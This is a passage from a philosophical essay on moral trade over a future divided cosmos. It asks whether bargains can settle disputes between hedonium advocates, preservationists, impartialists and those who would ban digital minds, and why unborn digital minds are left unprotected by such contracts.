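### Whom a bargain can satisfy

The hedonium objector has a good chance of persuading an individual owner to use a galaxy for digital musicians instead of hedonium. If the musicians enjoy 95% as much pleasure as hedonium, she can make up for his loss by adding about a twentieth of a galaxy of musicians in her own share. If they enjoy only 1% as much, she would need to add 99 galaxies of them, which she probably can't spare. He will also want to know whether she was going to create those musicians anyway, because if so, he gains nothing from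 her offer.

Preservationists can buy reserves together if they solve the problem of free riding. How much they can buy depends on how people first divided the cosmos. Under policy C, living people would have only 0.01% of it to trade, so even if they all contributed, they could offer impartialists very little in return for large reserves. If everyone owned an equal part and few people were impartialists, the others would start with most of it and could decline to sell. Bargaining therefore does much more to repair the share compromise if it happens before people set the shares.

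The prohibitionist faces two obstacles that no contract can remove. She needs an agreement with every owner who might ever make a digital mind, and the last one to sign can demand almost anything. She also has nothing to offer a committed impartialist, who would use any stars she gave him to make digital minds. She could promise to fill her own galaxies with happy humans instead, but they would replace only a minute fraction of the lives that a ban would prevent. In Ord's example, two people who disagree about gun control can trade because both also care about Oxfam, but the prohibitionist and the impartialist share no comparable cause.

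A bargain also can't protect anyone who takes no part in it. Chang's defence of tradable rights assumes that a contract between willing adults harms nobody else. But Ann and Bob could happily agree to let Bob create minds that suffer. Those minds would not exist when the two signed, so other people would have to forbid such agreements before the bargaining began.
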